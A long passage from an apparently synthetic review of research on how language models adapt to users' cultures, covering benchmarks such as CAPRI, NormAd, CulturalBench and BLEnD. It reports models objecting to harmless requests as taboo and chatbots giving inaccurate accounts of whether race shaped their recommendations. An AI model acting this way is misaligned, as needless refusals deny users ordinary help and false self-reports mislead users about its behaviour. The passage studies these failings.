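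Their dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 conversations adapted to ten countries, and 3,672 of these test the choice of measurement unit. Each conversation has several versions. In some the user gives no clues to their country, in others they give one or two, such as a phone number in the French format or a mention of the French shop Fnac, and in one they say where they are from. The user then asks about a picture, for example what temperature a thermometer shows. The researchers prompted the model to suit its answer to the user's preferences and cultural background. They scored only the unit, so "40 °C" and "30 °C" would both count as correct for a French user. In a separate task, they asked the model directly where the user came from.

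With one clue, the best model in each of four families identified the country about 80 per cent of the time, and with two clues, nearly always. But they still often gave the wrong unit. Their accuracy on units was roughly 30 to 60 per cent with no clues, since many countries share the metric system, and rose much more slowly as clues were added. Three of the four came closer to the right rate when the user stated where they were from. Llama did not, so it may not have reliably connected countries with their units.

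People also made mistakes on this task. The researchers recruited annotators who had lived in the country concerned for at least five of the past 15 years, though most now lived in the United States or Britain. The annotators gave a suitable unit 91 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent when a conversation contained clues that the user was American. These figures exclude annotators who mostly answered wrongly, so the true rates were lower. Some of the excluded annotators had kept using the units of the country where they now lived.

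### Working through the answer step by step

The gap in CAPRI shrank when the models reasoned in writing before answering, and shrank further when the prompt told them to work out the user's background first and then answer accordingly. With those instructions, the best models chose the right unit about as often as they identified the country, or more often. The smaller models improved too but still had a noticeable gap. With the same instructions, the largest Gemma model explicitly used the user's background to reach its answer in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for the smallest.

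Ryle denied that skilled people need this procedure of recalling a rule and then applying it. It works for models here, so knowledge they can state can guide what they do. The gap in CAPRI therefore depends partly on how developers set a model up. For example, developers can turn on reasoning before answering in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the models tested.

Reasoning helped much less with the social norms in CultureForest. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4's score on open questions fell slightly, from 48.0 to 45.5 on a scale from -100 to 100, while other models generally improved modestly. Units may be an unusually easy case, because once a model has worked out that the user is French, a single rule determines the answer. A CultureForest question involves three norms, and the model has to notice which of them the situation calls for.

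*CultureForest* also tried to separate knowing a norm from using it. It counted a model as knowing a norm if the model accepted the norm as true and rejected its opposite. By this measure, GPT-5.2 knew the fewest norms of the leading models, yet it was the most accurate at judging behavior. In the smallest versions of the Qwen model, knowing the relevant norms made almost no difference to accuracy. This knowledge began to help at about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and it helped larger versions more. Stating the relevant norms in the prompt helped every model but did not change their ranking much.

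### Training that changes conduct

Two of the teams found that training on descriptions can improve a model's advice, provided that developers turn the descriptions into examples of good answers. Training should not have this effect if models learn only to recite descriptions.

CulShield trained models on 658 new requests with hidden taboos, paired with example answers that declined the request, explained the taboo and suggested something else. The training data also included 2,432 questions based on the World Values Survey and a few direct questions about taboos. In English, Qwen3-8B both recognised a taboo and respected it in 29 per cent of cases before training and 75 per cent afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17 to 78 per cent. The models probably did not just memorise the answers, because CulShield left out training requests that closely resembled the test. But the training taught the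 models to warn the user, which is what the test rewards.

Arif and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the choice of training examples. They first trained models on scenarios that named only the country, each paired with good advice. This improved the models' advice by 5 to 12 percentage points for countries included in the training, but it also made the models more easily misled by false norms in the prompt. When the prompt stated a false norm, Llama gave the right advice 6 per cent of the time, down from 17 per cent before training.

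The researchers then added training examples in which the answer corrected a false norm before giving advice. Llama's success rate against false norms rose to 85 per cent, Gemma's to 88 and Qwen's to 92. The models did equally well on eight countries left out of the training, so they had learned a general way of handling claims about culture and not just more facts. But when the prompt stated a true norm, the models followed it 5 to 7 points less often than before any training. Arif and colleagues warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community.

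Even after training, the models' advice matched the documented norm less than 79 per cent of the time when they were given only the country. All the models were also small, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, because this type of experiment requires access to a model's inner workings. The leading commercial models may resist false norms better.

Descriptions can therefore improve both how well a model states norms and how well it acts on them. This counts against a strong version of Zhou and colleagues' argument, that descriptions can teach a model only stereotypes. The result doesn't show that the trained models became culturally competent, because the researchers drew both the lessons and the tests from the same kind of description. If the Cultural Atlas is wrong about gifts in Indonesia, a model that has learned the lesson perfectly will give an Indonesian host bad advice.

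### Caution where there is no taboo

Cultural competence also includes knowing when not to adapt. A model that acts on every norm it has learned will apply some where they don't hold. CulShield tests this by moving a taboo to a country where it does not apply. For example, a green hat is a good gift for a man in Saudi Arabia, where it has positive associations. Models wrongly treated such things as unacceptable in 9 to 48 per cent of answers, depending on the model and the language.

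A high score on the direct questions can therefore be misleading, because a model that objects to everything will also object to every taboo. The weakest model, PolyLM-13B, correctly answered 45 per cent of English questions about real taboos and wrongly objected in 42 per cent of harmless cases, so it barely distinguished the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro objected in only 11 per cent of harmless cases, the lowest rate in English. It also had one of the highest violation rates on hidden taboos, perhaps because it seldom issues warnings.

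These results depend on knowing that a taboo is absent, which is harder to establish than its presence. The team picked the new countries at random and used three language models to judge whether the behavior was acceptable there. They involved a human expert only if the models disagreed, and they dropped some disputed questions. If all three models had missed a little-known taboo, the test would have penalised a tested model for respecting it.

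### Recommendations that depend on who is asking

A chatbot can also adapt to a user without being asked. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) used roughly 120,000 artificial requests for recommendations of American universities and of neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. In some, the user stated their race and asked the chatbot to keep it in mind. In others, the user revealed it indirectly, for example by mentioning volunteer work with an organisation serving mainly Black communities, or by using dialect features. The researchers then used government statistics to find the share of people in each recommended place who belonged to the user's racial group.

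All the chatbots, which included versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, adapted strongly when non-White users stated their race. They adapted less strongly to indirect references. Dialect alone had little or no effect on which places they recommended, but it affected how they described those places. Although every student mentioned the same worries about cost, the chatbots emphasized part-time work more for those who wrote in a Black dialect and lenient admissions more for those who wrote in a Hispanic one.

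Some adaptation to indirect clues may be welcome. A student who volunteers in Black neighborhoods might like to hear about historically Black colleges, whatever the student's own race. But the student can't tell whether the chatbot responded to the volunteering or to a guess about race, and asking it doesn't help much. The researchers asked the chatbots whether race had influenced their recommendations, and the answers, like Esther R.'s account of her accent, were a poor guide to actual behavior. When Black users had revealed no identity, the neighborhoods that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended were on average 11 per cent Black. When they had revealed it and the model's answer was that race had played no part, the average was 18 per cent.

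Never adapting would also favor some users. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, because the default answers already suited them. Other users had to say more about themselves to get recommendations that matched them as well. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a chatbot should adapt when the user wants it to, and should be open about it whenever it adapts. The requests were artificial, the models date from 2024, and race in the United States is not the same as national culture, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

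Names are a particularly uncertain clue. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), an article on how ChatGPT responds to users' apparent politics, cites research in which models tied users' names to cultural attributes, with pronounced biases for Korean, Indian and Russian culture. CAPRI also uses names as clues, but it rewards the kind of inference that this research treats as stereotyping. A model gets credit for answering "Antoine" in the units used in France.

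The main difference is what happens if the guess is wrong. An Antoine from Chicago will notice that a temperature is in Celsius and can ask for Fahrenheit, but a student who never hears about a suitable university won't know to ask about it. Miao and colleagues chose units because adapting them is relatively safe, and they warn that adapting too much can perpetuate stereotypes.

### Fitting the group and missing the person

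Even when a user wants a chatbot to take their background into account, the chatbot may respond more to the group than to the user. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 World Values Survey questions for each of 1,000 survey respondents. The models received either no information about the person or a profile that included age, education, occupation and continent.

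For five of the models, the profile brought the answers closer to the person's own. The correlation rose from .58 to .61 for GPT-5.1 and from .34 to .61 for Llama-3.1-70B. But the answers also moved toward what was typical of the person's group. For 81 per cent of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the respondent's own answers were. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if the model had answered like another member of the group chosen at random.

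Some of this is unavoidable, because the safest guess about a little-known person is a typical answer, which is closer to the middle of the group than most members' own answers are. But safe guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B also moved toward the group's typical answers for 69 per cent of respondents, even though the profile made its answers less accurate.

The researchers also replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments, in which the person's background came out gradually. GPT-5.1's answers were then closer to the group's typical ones for only 32 per cent of respondents. They were no closer to the person's own answers, though, and the correlation with those was between .54 and .57, slightly lower than when the model knew nothing about the person. Another model, GPT-5, had played the user in these conversations, working from the same kind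 of profile, so they contained few of the personal details that might have helped. A smaller check with 80 real conversations also found that three of the four models tested shifted less toward the group's typical answers.

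## What cultural benchmarks measure

CulShield and CultureLens counted a model's advice as good when it agreed with a written description of a country. What a benchmark score means depends on where the reference answers (the answers counted as correct) come from. For many cultural benchmarks, they come from someone's account of how a group behaves.

### From a country profile to a right answer

NormAd, whose everyday scenes Adilazuarda and colleagues used as training data, is mainly a test. It contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NORMAD*, explain how they made it, and one of their Egyptian stories shows the steps:

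1. The team took its norms from the Cultural Atlas, the website of country profiles that CultureLens also relies on. A profile has roughly 5 to 10 norms on a subject such as dining.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo restated an Egyptian norm as a rule: guests should leave a little food on the plate, as a sign of abundance and appreciation.
3. The same model wrote a story in which Michael has dinner at his friend Tom's house and eats everything, to show how much he enjoyed it. The story doesn't mention Egypt.
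4. A question follows, asking whether what Michael did was acceptable. The reference answer is no.

In one version of the test, the model is given a story and the rule, and only has to compare them. In a harder version, it is given the name of the country instead of the rule and has to supply the rule itself. GPT-4 scored 87.6 per cent with the rule, while the best models scored between 51 and 56 per cent with only the country name. Those models are now long out of date, but other teams still build on the stories.

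The team asked for a third of the stories to be neutral, neither following nor breaking a norm. GPT-4 Turbo based these on the norms of a culturally distant country. In a Mexican example, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house when another friend arrives, and Alex offers the newcomer some of the meal. The reference answer is "neutral", so a Mexican who called this acceptable would be marked wrong. A custom that a profile omits because everyone takes it for granted could be labeled neutral in the same way.

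Rao and colleagues checked their material carefully, but mostly against the Cultural Atlas profiles. The checks didn't require anyone to find out whether people actually follow the rules, such as whether Egyptians leave food on their plates. The team used GPT-4 to look for rules that didn't follow from the Cultural Atlas, and discarded 93 stories after its last checks. Workers from the United States, Mexico and India then examined 300 stories, judging, among other things, whether the rule matched the profile and whether the answer matched the rule. They approved 84.2 per cent of what they saw.

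In one small check, three graduate students from each of India, China and South Korea answered 12 questions about their own country, with a hint about the value at stake. Their majority answers matched the reference answers 91.6 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the profiles are sound, but the check covered only 36 stories from three of the 75 countries.

### Written for Australians

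The Cultural Atlas is a much better source than comments about culture shock. Its *Our Process* describes desk research, interviews with community members, and reviews by those members and by outside experts before the broadcaster SBS approves a profile. Rao and colleagues chose the Atlas for this reason and describe its research as including "global community interviews".

According to the Cultural Atlas' *FAQ*, the people consulted are mostly based in Australia. The site covers the countries that Australia's largest migrant groups come from, and it exists to help Australians get along with those migrants. Its *About* page says that people who left decades ago may understand their country differently from those living there now. It also says that a profile may give extra attention to a minority religion if many of the country's migrants to Australia belong to it.

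These informants are in much the same position as the Pittsburghers who discussed their dialect online after moving south. They know a great deal, but the contrast with their new surroundings probably affects what they think is worth mentioning. The Atlas itself describes other people's ways of communicating by comparing them with an Australian norm.

The site also asks readers not to use its profiles to form expectations of an individual. NormAd partly follows this advice, since its questions concern what is acceptable in a country rather than what a given Egyptian will do. But each story has a single right answer and no reminder that the profile describes a dominant culture with many exceptions. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that a static test may perpetuate stereotypes.

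### When the lesson and the answer key share a source

Suppose a set of profiles contains 100 norms and is right about 80 of them. A model that has learned the profiles, or travel guides that repeat the same beliefs, will score 100 on a test made from the profiles. A model that knew what people in each country really do would score 80, because it would lose a point wherever the profiles are wrong, so a developer who went by the scores would pick the worse model.

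Testing cultural knowledge against descriptions is circular if the training text and the reference answers come from the same kind of description. A high score then shows that the model's answers match the description, but not whether they are right about the country. The same problem arose when Shi and colleagues trained models on some CultureBank records and tested them on others, and when Arif and colleagues drew both lessons and questions from the Cultural Atlas.

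A test can share a source with the material a learner studied and still measure knowledge of the subject if the source is accurate, as when a chemistry exam is based on a good textbook. But few people have checked cultural descriptions against how people behave, and studies of self-reports suggest that errors are common in some areas, such as how people reply to a compliment. A larger test made from the same profiles would measure agreement with the profiles more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether they are accurate.

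Replacing the profile with people's own answers removes some of the circularity, but the result still measures agreement. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that infers a group's shared answers from how much its members agree, then gives each person a "competence" score for how closely they match those answers. Some of the ten models tested had higher competence scores than people on certain subjects. According to the paper, this means they agreed more closely with the majority, not that they had better cultural knowledge. A woman whose village has its own wedding customs could score lower than a model that has no information about the village.

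### One sentence as fact, bias and advice

The Cultural Atlas contains sentences much like the invented example "People in X avoid direct criticism." Its *Singaporean Culture* describes people who seldom give a direct "no", and its *South Korean Culture* describes South Koreans in nearly the same words. Either the two countries are very alike in this respect, or the writers reused a paragraph, or both.

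The invented sentence could become a multiple-choice question on a knowledge test. The question would describe a manager in X who has read a colleague's weak report, and a model would choose her most likely response: "She tells him that it is weak" or "She praises one part and suggests another look at the rest." The second, indirect response would be the reference answer.

In a stereotype test modeled on BBQ, a manager from X and a manager from Y have both read the report, and the question is which of them avoided saying it was weak. The text doesn't include this information, so the reference answer is "can't tell." A model that picks the manager from X counts as biased.

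A model can answer both questions correctly, because one is about a tendency in a group and the other is about a particular person. A conflict arises when researchers record the generalisation itself as a stereotype. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024) lists pairs of a group and an attribute, along with how many annotators in a country regard each pair as a stereotype. If such a list paired "people from X" with "indirect", one developer might train a model not to say that people from X are indirect, while another might reward the same statement as cultural knowledge.

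Some statements could count as either cultural knowledge or stereotypes. In *Saudi Arabian Culture*, a Cultural Atlas profile, Evason writes "as a broad generalisation" that Saudi women tend to communicate more indirectly and with more reserve. A team collecting norms might record this as a fact about Saudi Arabia, while a team collecting gender stereotypes might record it as a bias.

The sentence may also be a poor guide to a colleague, even if it is accurate. Suppose that 70 per cent of people in X prefer indirect criticism, and that 10 per cent of those people would ask a chatbot for blunt comments on a draft, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 people from X, 7 of the 70 and 18 of the other 30 would ask for blunt comments. If Ana, who comes from X, asks for them, the chance that she prefers indirect criticism is therefore 7 in 25, or 28 per cent.

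A chatbot that softened its comments because of where Ana comes from would apply a true generalisation but ignore better evidence. Neither the knowledge test nor the stereotype test would catch this, because the first involves no real individual and the second gives no information about the individuals it involves.

There seems to be no published count of how often the same generalisation appears as knowledge in one dataset and as a stereotype in another. The nearest thing is StereoKG, in which Deshpande and colleagues did not separate knowledge from stereotypes. *SeeGULL Multilingual* reports its overlap only with an earlier English list of stereotypes. That overlap was about 5 per cent overall, ranging from 4.8 per cent for Tamil to 13.2 per cent for the Spanish collected in Spain.

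Counting the overlap between a knowledge test and a stereotype dataset would be feasible but laborious. Someone would have to make thousands of judgments about whether phrases such as "seldom gives a direct no" and "indirect" are the same claim. The count would also depend on who annotated the stereotypes, because annotators in two countries that share a language often disagreed about which pairs of group and trait were stereotypes.

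### Faults that researchers find in cultural tests

Many researchers know that their tests are limited. The limitations listed in the 57 papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed included narrow coverage, the possible collection of stereotypes, and, in 28 per cent of papers, categories too coarse to capture variation within a group. This last limitation is unsurprising, since 36 per cent of the papers used nationality to distinguish cultures.

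The survey counts the limitations that authors report, so a low figure may only mean that few authors mentioned the problem. Just 12 per cent acknowledged that their data stay the same while culture changes. Yet nearly every benchmark is a fixed list of questions, and Zhou and colleagues describe cultural benchmarks in general as largely static.

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined a smaller set of benchmarks themselves, asking what each one takes culture to be. They distinguish four framings:

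- **Knowledge:** culture is a body of facts, traditions and symbols that a model can recall, as in CulturalBench.
- **Preference:** culture is a set of shared attitudes, as in NormAd's judgments of what is acceptable.
- **Dynamics:** culture is something people perform in a particular situation, for an audience. CuLEmo, a test about emotions, is one of their examples.
- **Bias:** culture appears in the form of stereotypes that a model should not reproduce, as in BBQ.

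They find that most prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge and preference. Enacted practice falls under dynamics, the hardest category to write tests for because the right response depends on who is speaking to whom.

They also identify six recurring faults. Their text refers to 20 benchmarks, but the table where they mark the faults has 21 rows, and the counts below use the table.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked, out of 21 | What goes wrong |
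|---|---|---|
| Skewed sources | 20 | Material from sites such as Reddit overrepresents Western, urban and male users |
| Countries as cultures | 6 | One label covers people of different languages, religions and ethnic groups |
| Annotators as representatives | 16 | A few people's answers stand for a whole group |
| Simplified morality | 7 | A judgment that depends on the story becomes a point on a scale |
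| Assumed consensus | 6 | The majority's answer is correct and disagreement is noise |
| Missing context | 4 | Questions leave out the history and relationships behind a norm |

The counts are rough. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and don't present them as representative. Some of their decisions are puzzling. They don't mark NormAd as treating countries as cultures, although each of its stories belongs to one of 75 countries, or BBQ as missing context, although their text gives it as an example of that fault. The list of six faults is more useful for checking a benchmark than for estimating how common the faults are.

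### Why a fixed answer misses a practice

In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that better reference answers would not be enough. Comparing a response with a fixed example assumes a single idea of a good response, but people in the same culture disagree about what is good, and the right response also depends on the occasion.

A test could ask whether Korean emails to a superior often begin with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather, and a model could correctly answer yes. Writing a suitable greeting is a different task, because it depends on the month, the recipient's seniority, and whether the two people have already exchanged several emails that morning. A reference email with a line about autumn leaves would not help grade a message sent in March, or one that rightly had no greeting.

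Scoring answers one at a time can also hide repetition. When asked about food in West Java, models kept naming seblak, a local dish. Each mention might be acceptable, but a person from West Java who used the system for a week would notice that it never seemed to mention any other dish.

Oh and colleagues also object to considering culture only in tests with "culture" in the name. They cite a finding that 28 per cent of MMLU, a widely used general knowledge exam, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. A model can therefore gain or lose points for cultural reasons on a test that most people regard as neutral.

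Their argument counts more against tests with a single right answer than against testing itself. A panel of Korean office workers could grade the emails, for example, and their disagreements would also be informative. That would be slower and more expensive than matching answers to a key, which is presumably why so few teams do it.

Comparing a model's survey answers with a population's does not require one correct answer, but the comparison can be unstable. Oh and colleagues cite evidence that irrelevant changes in prompt style shift a model's opinions as much as instructions about culture do. The experiment they cite measured something slightly different. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with an option's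 text instead of its number.

On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human survey. That figure measures how much real populations differ, not how much naming a culture in the prompt changes the answers. Still, a finding that a model's values are closest to those of France may be unreliable, because listing the options in the opposite order might have made another country the closest match.

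In a separate test, Khan and colleagues instructed the models to answer as people from each country would. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers 6.14 times as much as different countries' answers differed from one another. Using a program to optimise the prompt with examples reduced this ratio to 1.94. By this measure, German respondents' answers would usually be closer to Japanese respondents' answers than those of a model told to answer as a Japanese person.

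The answer options offered can even create a finding. Another team had reported that GPT-4o placed different values on human lives in different countries. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they forced the model to prefer one country's lives over another's, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Khan and colleagues don't reject survey comparisons altogether, but a result that appears under only one format is weak evidence about the model.

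### What insiders' questions can show

Some cultural knowledge raises none of these difficulties. A scheduling assistant that books a meeting in Seoul on a public holiday has made a mistake, regardless of who compiled the calendar. The same goes for errors about laws, currencies and temperature units. Circularity is also harmless here, because an official list of public holidays determines which days are holidays. Tests of such facts measure real and useful knowledge, even if nobody would call it cultural competence.

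The best defence of testing knowledge of customs is that people who live by the customs can write and check the questions. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had people propose questions from their own experience, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve a seat (a packet of tissues). An AI assistant helped with the wording and the wrong options. Five other people for each of 45 countries and regions, selected by nationality and by where they had lived before age 18, then answered the questions. They could choose several answers or say that none was right.

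A question was kept only if at least four of the five panel members agreed on an answer, which cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696. This removes many individual quirks and much of what only an outsider would believe, but it also removes customs that vary within a country. A random panel of five would reach the threshold about 98 per cent of the time for an answer that 95 per cent of a country's people would give, but only about 34 per cent of the time for one that 60 per cent would give. The test therefore consists mainly of questions on which people in the country agree, plus a few on which the panel happened to agree.

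BLEnD takes a similar approach to everyday life, including food, sport, family and work. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used an enlarged version covering 33 language-place pairs. Local people answered questions such as when people usually have dinner, without using search engines or language models. For most of the places added in 2026, though, the questions were translations of existing ones, so local people often didn't choose what was asked.

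The table gives the best scores on both tests, in per cent. The BLEnD figures are averages for the newly added places, and the CulturalBench figures are for OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since replaced.

| Test and format | Best score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, choosing one of four options | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| CulturalBench, judging all four options correctly | 61.4 | 92.4 |
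| BLEnD 2026, choosing one of four options | 94.8 | Not reported |
| BLEnD 2026, short written answers | 59.5 | Not reported |

Multiple-choice questions are now nearly useless for telling good models apart, and they were always easy to answer for the wrong reasons. Chiu and colleagues showed this with a program that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name, as chopsticks are with China. It scored 40.4 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. The same method can also work on BLEnD questions, because their wrong options are typical answers from other countries.

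The stricter CulturalBench format, which requires all four options to be judged correctly, overstates models' shortcomings. If errors were independent, a model that got all four right 61.4 per cent of the time would be judging about 89 per cent of single options correctly, compared with about 98 per cent for people. The gap is still clear, and it was largest on questions with more than one right answer. Models averaged 49.6 per cent on questions with one right answer and 20.9 per cent on those with several, while people's scores on the two types differed by only 6.1 points. On questions with several right answers, the test did detect something like stereotyping in the social sense, because models tended to settle on the famous answer, such as chopsticks in China, where people also use spoons.

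BLEnD's low scores for written answers have several causes. One is that a program grades the answers by comparing them word for word with the accepted ones, after allowing for things like grammatical endings. When one team had people grade its Persian answers instead, the score rose by 18 percentage points. Language is another cause, since the top-ranked system scored 32 per cent on questions about Morocco in Arabic but 47.8 per cent in English. It scored 82.2 per cent on questions about Singapore in English.

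Some of the highest scores may reflect memorisation. Several systems did much better on places in the original BLEnD, which has been public since 2024, than on the new ones, and two had perfect scores for China. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that companies had trained models on the published questions, so they base their main results on the new data. *MSQA* (2026), a newer test of 1,064 natively sourced questions, also requires written answers, and its scoring penalises wrong answers and refusing to answer too often.

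Questions written by insiders reduce outsider bias, but they still test statements rather than conduct. BLEnD's respondents reported what is usual where they live, and their reports can be wrong in the same ways as other reports. The correct option in a multiple-choice question is the one with the most votes. One of the competition's top teams therefore instructed its models to favor nationally prominent norms where regions differ. This helps in the competition but would be a bad rule for a chatbot talking to someone from one of those regions.

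The organisers also told question writers to avoid stereotypical subjects, such as who usually does the household chores. This keeps some offensive generalisations out of the answer key, but it also means that scores don't measure how a model handles housework, which is a large part of family life.

### Claims that a score can support

A score of 94.8 per cent on BLEnD's multiple-choice questions does not mean that a system is 95 per cent culturally competent. The table lists suggested ways for companies to describe such results more accurately.

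| Kind of test | What a high score supports |
|---|---|
| Stories based on country profiles, such as NormAd | The model's judgments of etiquette usually agree with the profiles' account of each country's dominant customs |
| Questions that local people answer, such as CulturalBench and BLEnD | The model usually gives the answer that was most common among a few people from that place, on the subjects covered |
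| Comparisons with survey answers | With this wording and these options, the model's answers are close to what respondents reported |
| Official facts and units | The model knows the fact, or uses the right unit, in the situations tested |
| Stereotype tests, such as BBQ | The model seldom applies the listed stereotypes to a person when the text gives no reason to |

Developers could support a stronger claim by testing the same generalisation in several ways. For "people in X avoid direct criticism", they could check whether a model describes it as a common tendency, declines to use it to guess which of two managers was indirect, and gives blunt comments to a user from X who asks for them. A model that did all of this would be using the generalisation as a first guess and dropping it when a person gave it reason to. Separate scores on a knowledge test and a stereotype test can't show this,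 because the two tests rarely concern the same belief.

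## Learning from interaction and designing for a named audience

When a chatbot gives Ana the blunt comments she asks for, even though most people in X would prefer gentler ones, it is responding to her rather than to a description of her country. People learn much of their culture from how others respond to them, and some researchers want models to learn from interaction too. Others want systems to recognise what they don't know and ask about it, or want developers to build for a narrower purpose. The evidence for all these proposals is still limited.

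### What a transcript leaves out

Zhou and colleagues suggest studying conversations in which people enforce or dispute a norm, such as the quarrel in which Patricia insulted Lupe's Spanish. Both girls assume that Spanish matters, so the quarrel strengthens the link between speaking Spanish and being Mexican even though they disagree about Lupe. A dataset of cultural facts could record the link, but it would not show how people maintain it.

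A model would need more than the words to interpret the quarrel, since "What are you looking at?" could be friendly between girls who were not in rival gangs. A record of earlier encounters might show whether Patricia usually objects to Lupe's Spanish or was looking for a fight that day. The reactions of other students would show whether they thought the insult was fair.

Text datasets rarely include such information, but Zhou and colleagues point to partial substitutes. Reddit users vote on comments and can attach labels to their names, which gives some indication of what a community approves of and who belongs to it. The STAC corpus records conversations between people playing a game, along with the state of the game and the players' actions, so researchers can compare what players said with what they did.

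### Predicting how a community will react

In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested whether models can predict reactions on Reddit. They collected 9,947 popular comments from 207 communities on news about the coronavirus in 2020. Two versions of Google's Gemini read each article and wrote a comment. The prompt did not mention the community in one condition, gave its name in another, and in a third added the community's self-description and an instruction to reason before writing. OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled the tone of the real and simulated comments, and the researchers grouped the tones into positive, negative and neutral or mixed attitudes.

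Information about the community helped the models reproduce its general character, such as how negative its comments usually were, but helped much less with predictions about particular articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the community's attitude 59 per cent of the time without the name and 63 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it 63 per cent of the time without the name, 62 per cent with it, and 60 per cent when it also had the description and reasoned before answering.

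The difference is clearest in sarcasm. About 22 per cent of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's when it had no information about the community. With the fullest prompt, the model's share also fell to 22 per cent, but its sarcasm was often in the wrong places, and its comments matched the tone of a real reaction to the same article less often than before (31 per cent, down from 36).

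These scores should be judged against a realistic ceiling, because members of a community disagree. The most popular real comment matched the community's attitude only 68 per cent of the time, so the models were not far below what any single comment could achieve. Still, the popular comments were much better than the best model at ranking articles by how favorably people reacted, with a correlation of .57 compared with .34. The results show that a community's name and description are a poor substitute for knowing how it reacts. But Wen and colleagues only prompted the models, so the results do not show whether a model trained on the community's past disputes would do better.

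### Offers that people are expected to refuse

A more direct test of conduct uses taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger, "Be my guest this time," the passenger should insist on paying. In *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 such scenes and had models reply as one of the people in each scene. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation written for the scene.

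The right reply depends on the relationship as well as the words. An employee whose boss offers to pour her a coffee should decline at first. A chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone should accept it, because refusing could seem disrespectful. The table gives the percentage of suitable replies in scenes that called for taarof and scenes that did not.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
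|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models did about as well as non-Iranians, and ordinary politeness did not help them much. A standard classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent of those replies were suitable. Sadr and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer ones may do better.

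Writing the scenes in Persian improved every model. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English scenes made little difference to the three larger models. This may be because English text with the label "Iran" mostly describes Iranians, while Persian text contains many examples of people practising taarof. That would resemble the earlier finding that a name common in a group often brought a model's answers closer to the group's own than a label for the group did. But Persian text also includes explanations of taarof, so the result doesn't show which kind of text helped.

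Models can learn taarof from examples. With 12 sample scenes and replies in the prompt, Llama 3's score rose from 37.2 to 57.6 per cent. Preference training, which showed the model suitable and unsuitable replies, raised it to 79.5 per cent. The model also improved slightly in scenes where taarof was out of place, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

This is good evidence that examples of conduct can change a model's conduct, but it isn't quite learning from interaction. Each scene has only one reply, so the model never finds out how the other person would respond. Descriptions still determine which replies count as suitable, because Sadr and colleagues took the expectations from 15 academic and cultural references. The one for the boss's coffee, for example, comes from the Cultural Atlas. Native speakers didn't meet the expectations in almost a fifth of the scenes that called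 for taarof. They may have made mistakes, or the references may describe a stricter etiquette than people practise.

Some replies also contained stereotypes that had nothing to do with taarof. When a woman offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined because it was not considered appropriate "given our genders". Refusing was the expected reply, so a score based only on refusal would miss the stereotype in the reason given.

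*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that politeness rituals are too small a part of a culture to show whether a model is suited to it. This is a fair objection to using the score to measure competence in Iranian culture. But the narrow subject also let the team specify who was speaking to whom, which broader tests often leave out.

### Practice conversations between models

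Recordings of real conversations are scarce and often private, so some researchers have models generate conversations instead. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, had a large Llama model play both people in scenes set in Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. They kept about 500 conversations after filtering. A model also wrote down the intention behind each remark, sometimes with a comment on what people in that culture expect.

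They trained smaller models on these conversations and intentions, then had the models predict how real respondents answered 44 questions from the World Values Survey. To find out what helped, they also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the conversations alone, on the intentions alone, and on other kinds of conversations.

| Training material | Correct predictions, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6 |
| Conversations based on Wikipedia articles about the cultures | 32.4 |
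| Role-play about cultural facts, such as local dishes | 31.5 |
| Conversations about mathematics | 32.6 |
| Intentions only | 31.2 |
| Social conversations only | 34.5 |
| Social conversations and intentions | 39.7 |

Comments on the speakers' intentions helped only when the model also learned to take part in the conversations. That fits the Boston dinners, where parents explained manners while their children were asking for food. But the benefit was much smaller for some other models, and Qwen2.5-7B became slightly less accurate.

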